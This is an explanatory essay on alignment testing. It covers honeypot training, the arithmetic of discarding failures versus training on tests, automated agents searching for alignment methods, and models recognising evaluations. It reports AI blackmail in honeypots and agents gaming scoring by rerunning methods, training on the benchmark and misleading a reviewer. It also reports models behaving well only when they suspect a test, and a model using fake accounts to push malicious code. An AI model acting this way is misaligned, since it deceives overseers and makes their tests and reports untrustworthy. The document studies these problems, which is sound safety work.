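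Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly on honeypots like these. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The experiments don't show exactly why the advice carried over to the audit. Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution but did not rewrite the honeypot responses. The rewriting mattered a lot, since without it the advice dataset lowered the honeypot rate only to 19%. Honeypot responses with the same rewriting might also have done better on the audit.

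Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mix cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that started with less training than Sonnet 4. The researchers also turned the documents into questions and answers. Models trained on the original documents were clearly better at recalling the constitution than models trained on the question-and-answer version, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

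A method that does well on a test may lose its advantage in later training. To check for this, the researchers put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. The versions that had first been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage.

### Discarding failures or training on the test

In 2025 alignment researchers debated a calculation that shows why it matters how a test is used. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended even when nobody is checking. A test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea.

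Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

Now suppose the developer also penalizes the model during training for failing the test. If a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training may make that change instead of aligning the model. In the worst case, every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%. If only half of the misaligned models that would otherwise have failed learned to pass, the chance would be about 15%.

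A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. When the two tests' errors are independent, the second passes 90% of the aligned models that passed the first and only 10% of the misaligned ones.

| How the developer uses the tests | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on one easily circumvented test | 10% | 1 |
| Discards failures on one test | 50% | 5.6 |
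| Discards failures on two tests with identical errors | 50% | 5.6 |
| Discards failures on two tests, and the second catches half of the misaligned models the first missed | 64% | 7.9 |
| Discards failures on two independent tests | 90% | 11.1 |

All these figures follow from one formula:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

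The odds before testing are 1 to 9. One test multiplies them by 9. Two independent tests multiply them by 81, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Two honeypots with the same structure would share many errors, so they would not be independent. A honeypot test and a broad audit should share fewer, though they may still share some if the same language model wrote the scenarios or graded the responses for both.

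By the same formula, testing hardly helps if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A developer doesn't know these pass rates in advance. It can estimate one of them by deliberately training models with known faults and counting how many the test catches. But planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than faults that arise by accident.

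### Ideas that fail together and tests that wear out

The calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. But a developer's ideas often come from the same few people and rest on the same assumptions, so they may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only a 34% chance of being aligned, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps going until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 35% of the time.

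In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Some model will eventually pass the test either way, so a developer who never gives up has only a 10% chance of ending up with an aligned model. Discarding models that fail is no better than having no test, unless the developer treats repeated failures as a reason to stop.

Repeated selection can also make a test less reliable. Developers usually choose their next idea based on earlier results and keep the model with the highest score instead of the first to pass. Each result leaks a little information about the test, a problem that the Ladder limits on public leaderboards. If repeated selection raised the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 25%.

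An alignment test usually stays informative longer when developers use it only to choose among training methods than when they train on it. A developer who sees 20 scores learns only a little about the test, while training on the test can adjust billions of parameters at every step to improve the score.

### The case for training on a proxy

Some researchers reply that training on a proxy for alignment can be worthwhile even if it makes the proxy less useful as a test. The training may increase the share of models that are aligned before any testing (the base rate) enough to make up for the weaker test.

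By the formula, if the developer discards models that fail one test, a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If training on the test made it useless, the developer would do better by training on it only if more than half of the trained models were aligned. If the test still passed aligned models three times as often as misaligned ones, more than 25% would be enough. Such a rise in the share of aligned models is most plausible early in training, when a model can't yet fake good behaviour, provided that what it learns then lasts.

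Cost is another reason to train on a proxy. A developer that can afford only five runs has a 63% chance of getting a model that passes one test, and a 38% chance of getting one that passes two independent tests. If no model passes, it has to release one that failed, find more money or release nothing. Using the failures to work out which ideas to drop is better than continuing to pick at random.

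Anthropic's experiments give some support to both sides. Honeypot training greatly improved the honeypot score but hardly changed the audit result, so it doesn't seem to have raised the base rate much. The advice dataset was also a proxy for alignment, because Claude wrote it to match the constitution, and training on it improved both the honeypot score and the audit result. The dataset looked very different from the honeypot test, so a good score on that test was still informative. This suggests training on proxies that are unlike the tests and keeping the tests for selection.

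Kutasov and colleagues used the honeypot test to compare many versions of their data, so it was not fully held out even for the advice dataset. Choosing the best-scoring version may have made the final 1% slightly too low, but it can't explain a fall from 22%.

### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

AI agents can now carry out this search much faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent read earlier research and the scores of methods already tried, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. A team worked for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped improving.

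Every fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. The score on each was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The selection rule combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks, and another closes 50% on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average (62% versus 50%) but the lower geometric mean (34% versus 50%), so the rule selects the second.

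Multiplying scores only makes sense if zero is meaningful, and here it means no improvement over the original model. If a method fails to improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others. This prevents a method from winning because of a single easy benchmark, but it also makes the rule sensitive to noise. With 200 questions, about the average here, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a method with a small real gain could measure below the original model and get an overall score of zero.

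Methods also had to meet minimum standards on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. The evaluator rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the original model's score. On a 200-question test, the interval extends up to 7 points either side, so a method could lower the model's score by several points and still pass. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as preserving general capability, and the newer version says "largely preserving".

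The researchers kept two further checks out of the search. The first was a benchmark that the agents never saw, which the researchers used to choose the highest-scoring of the leading methods. They then tested that method with Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke misbehaviour in simulated conversations. They had not used Petri to choose anything, so best-of-N bias did not affect the Petri results.

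The table shows the best score for five of the ten faults and how the held-out benchmark differed from those in the search.

| Fault | Gap closed in the search | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
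| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries for errors |
| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pressure from the user |

These search scores are somewhat too high because each is the best of many scores, usually more than 150. The held-out results are more convincing. For all ten faults, the method with the best search score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The result shows that some of the gain carried over, but not that the search found the best method.

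The methods chosen for further testing also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the Petri audits and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, which fits Anthropic's experience with honeypots.

In some runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged to be novel. These novel methods did at least as well as the usual methods on the search benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A developer who looked only at the search benchmarks could therefore have chosen the method that was worse on sycophancy.

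Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the safety researchers got one attempt per idea and could not see any results, while the agents could try well over a hundred methods and learn from each score, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of who has better ideas.

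A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, sometimes in more than one way. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data to imitate the benchmark, which would have meant training models for the test used to select methods. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

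In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to score well on Petri. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison probably overstates how well the automated method works, because Petri was no longer a held-out test. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test or to refuse harmless requests.

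### When the model recognises the test

A misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so developers depend more on monitoring the model in use. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Recent models often recognise tests. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security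 and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as resisting a shutdown.

These figures don't measure the share of misaligned models that hide their behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do. The calculation requires an estimate of how often models pass tests they would have failed if they hadn't recognised them. The table shows what happens when some misaligned models recognise every test and always pass, while the other misaligned models and all the aligned ones behave as before.

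| Misaligned models that recognise the tests and pass | Chance of alignment after one test | After two otherwise independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 34% | 45% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 100% | 9% | 8% |

The last row is the worst case, in which every misaligned model recognises the tests. The chance is slightly below 10% because aligned models still fail by mistake and misaligned ones never fail.

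If even a small share of misaligned models recognise that they are being tested, adding tests becomes much less useful, because the same models can pass all of them. If 10% of misaligned models recognise every test, no number of passed tests can raise the probability that a model is aligned above 53%. Adding more honeypots then helps much less than building one test the model can't recognise.

Models' ability to recognise tests can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. Suppose models trained by method A misbehave 10% of the time when they don't suspect a test, and those trained by method B do so 15% of the time. Neither group misbehaves when it suspects a test. If A's models recognise 20% of tests and B's recognise 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8% and 6%. A developer relying on the test would choose B, although A is safer in real use.

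During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they recognized that they were being tested. If they behaved better because they recognized the tests, their better scores are not a reason to prefer the newer training methods.

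A developer can deal with part of this problem by rejecting training methods that make models recognise tests more often, as Chen and colleagues did in some experiments. But if the developer measures recognition only by what models say, this rule may favour models that recognise tests without saying so.

More realistic tests are another remedy. UK AISI extended Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models much less often considered that they might be in a test than they did in Petri itself. UK AISI also recreated tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent to find out how much of this suspicion came from the tasks themselves.

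Alignment tests can still reveal differences between models, even when the models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, though it warned that its tests covered few scenarios.

Developers also need to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In their post, cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave little or no estimate of the effect. Without that estimate, nobody can tell which row of the table above is closest to the truth.

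Failures are easier to interpret than passes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against excusing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought the people involved were simulated. When they recreated the July evaluation, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In the calculation, even if half of all misaligned models recognised the test and passed, a model that failed would have only about a 2% chance of being aligned.
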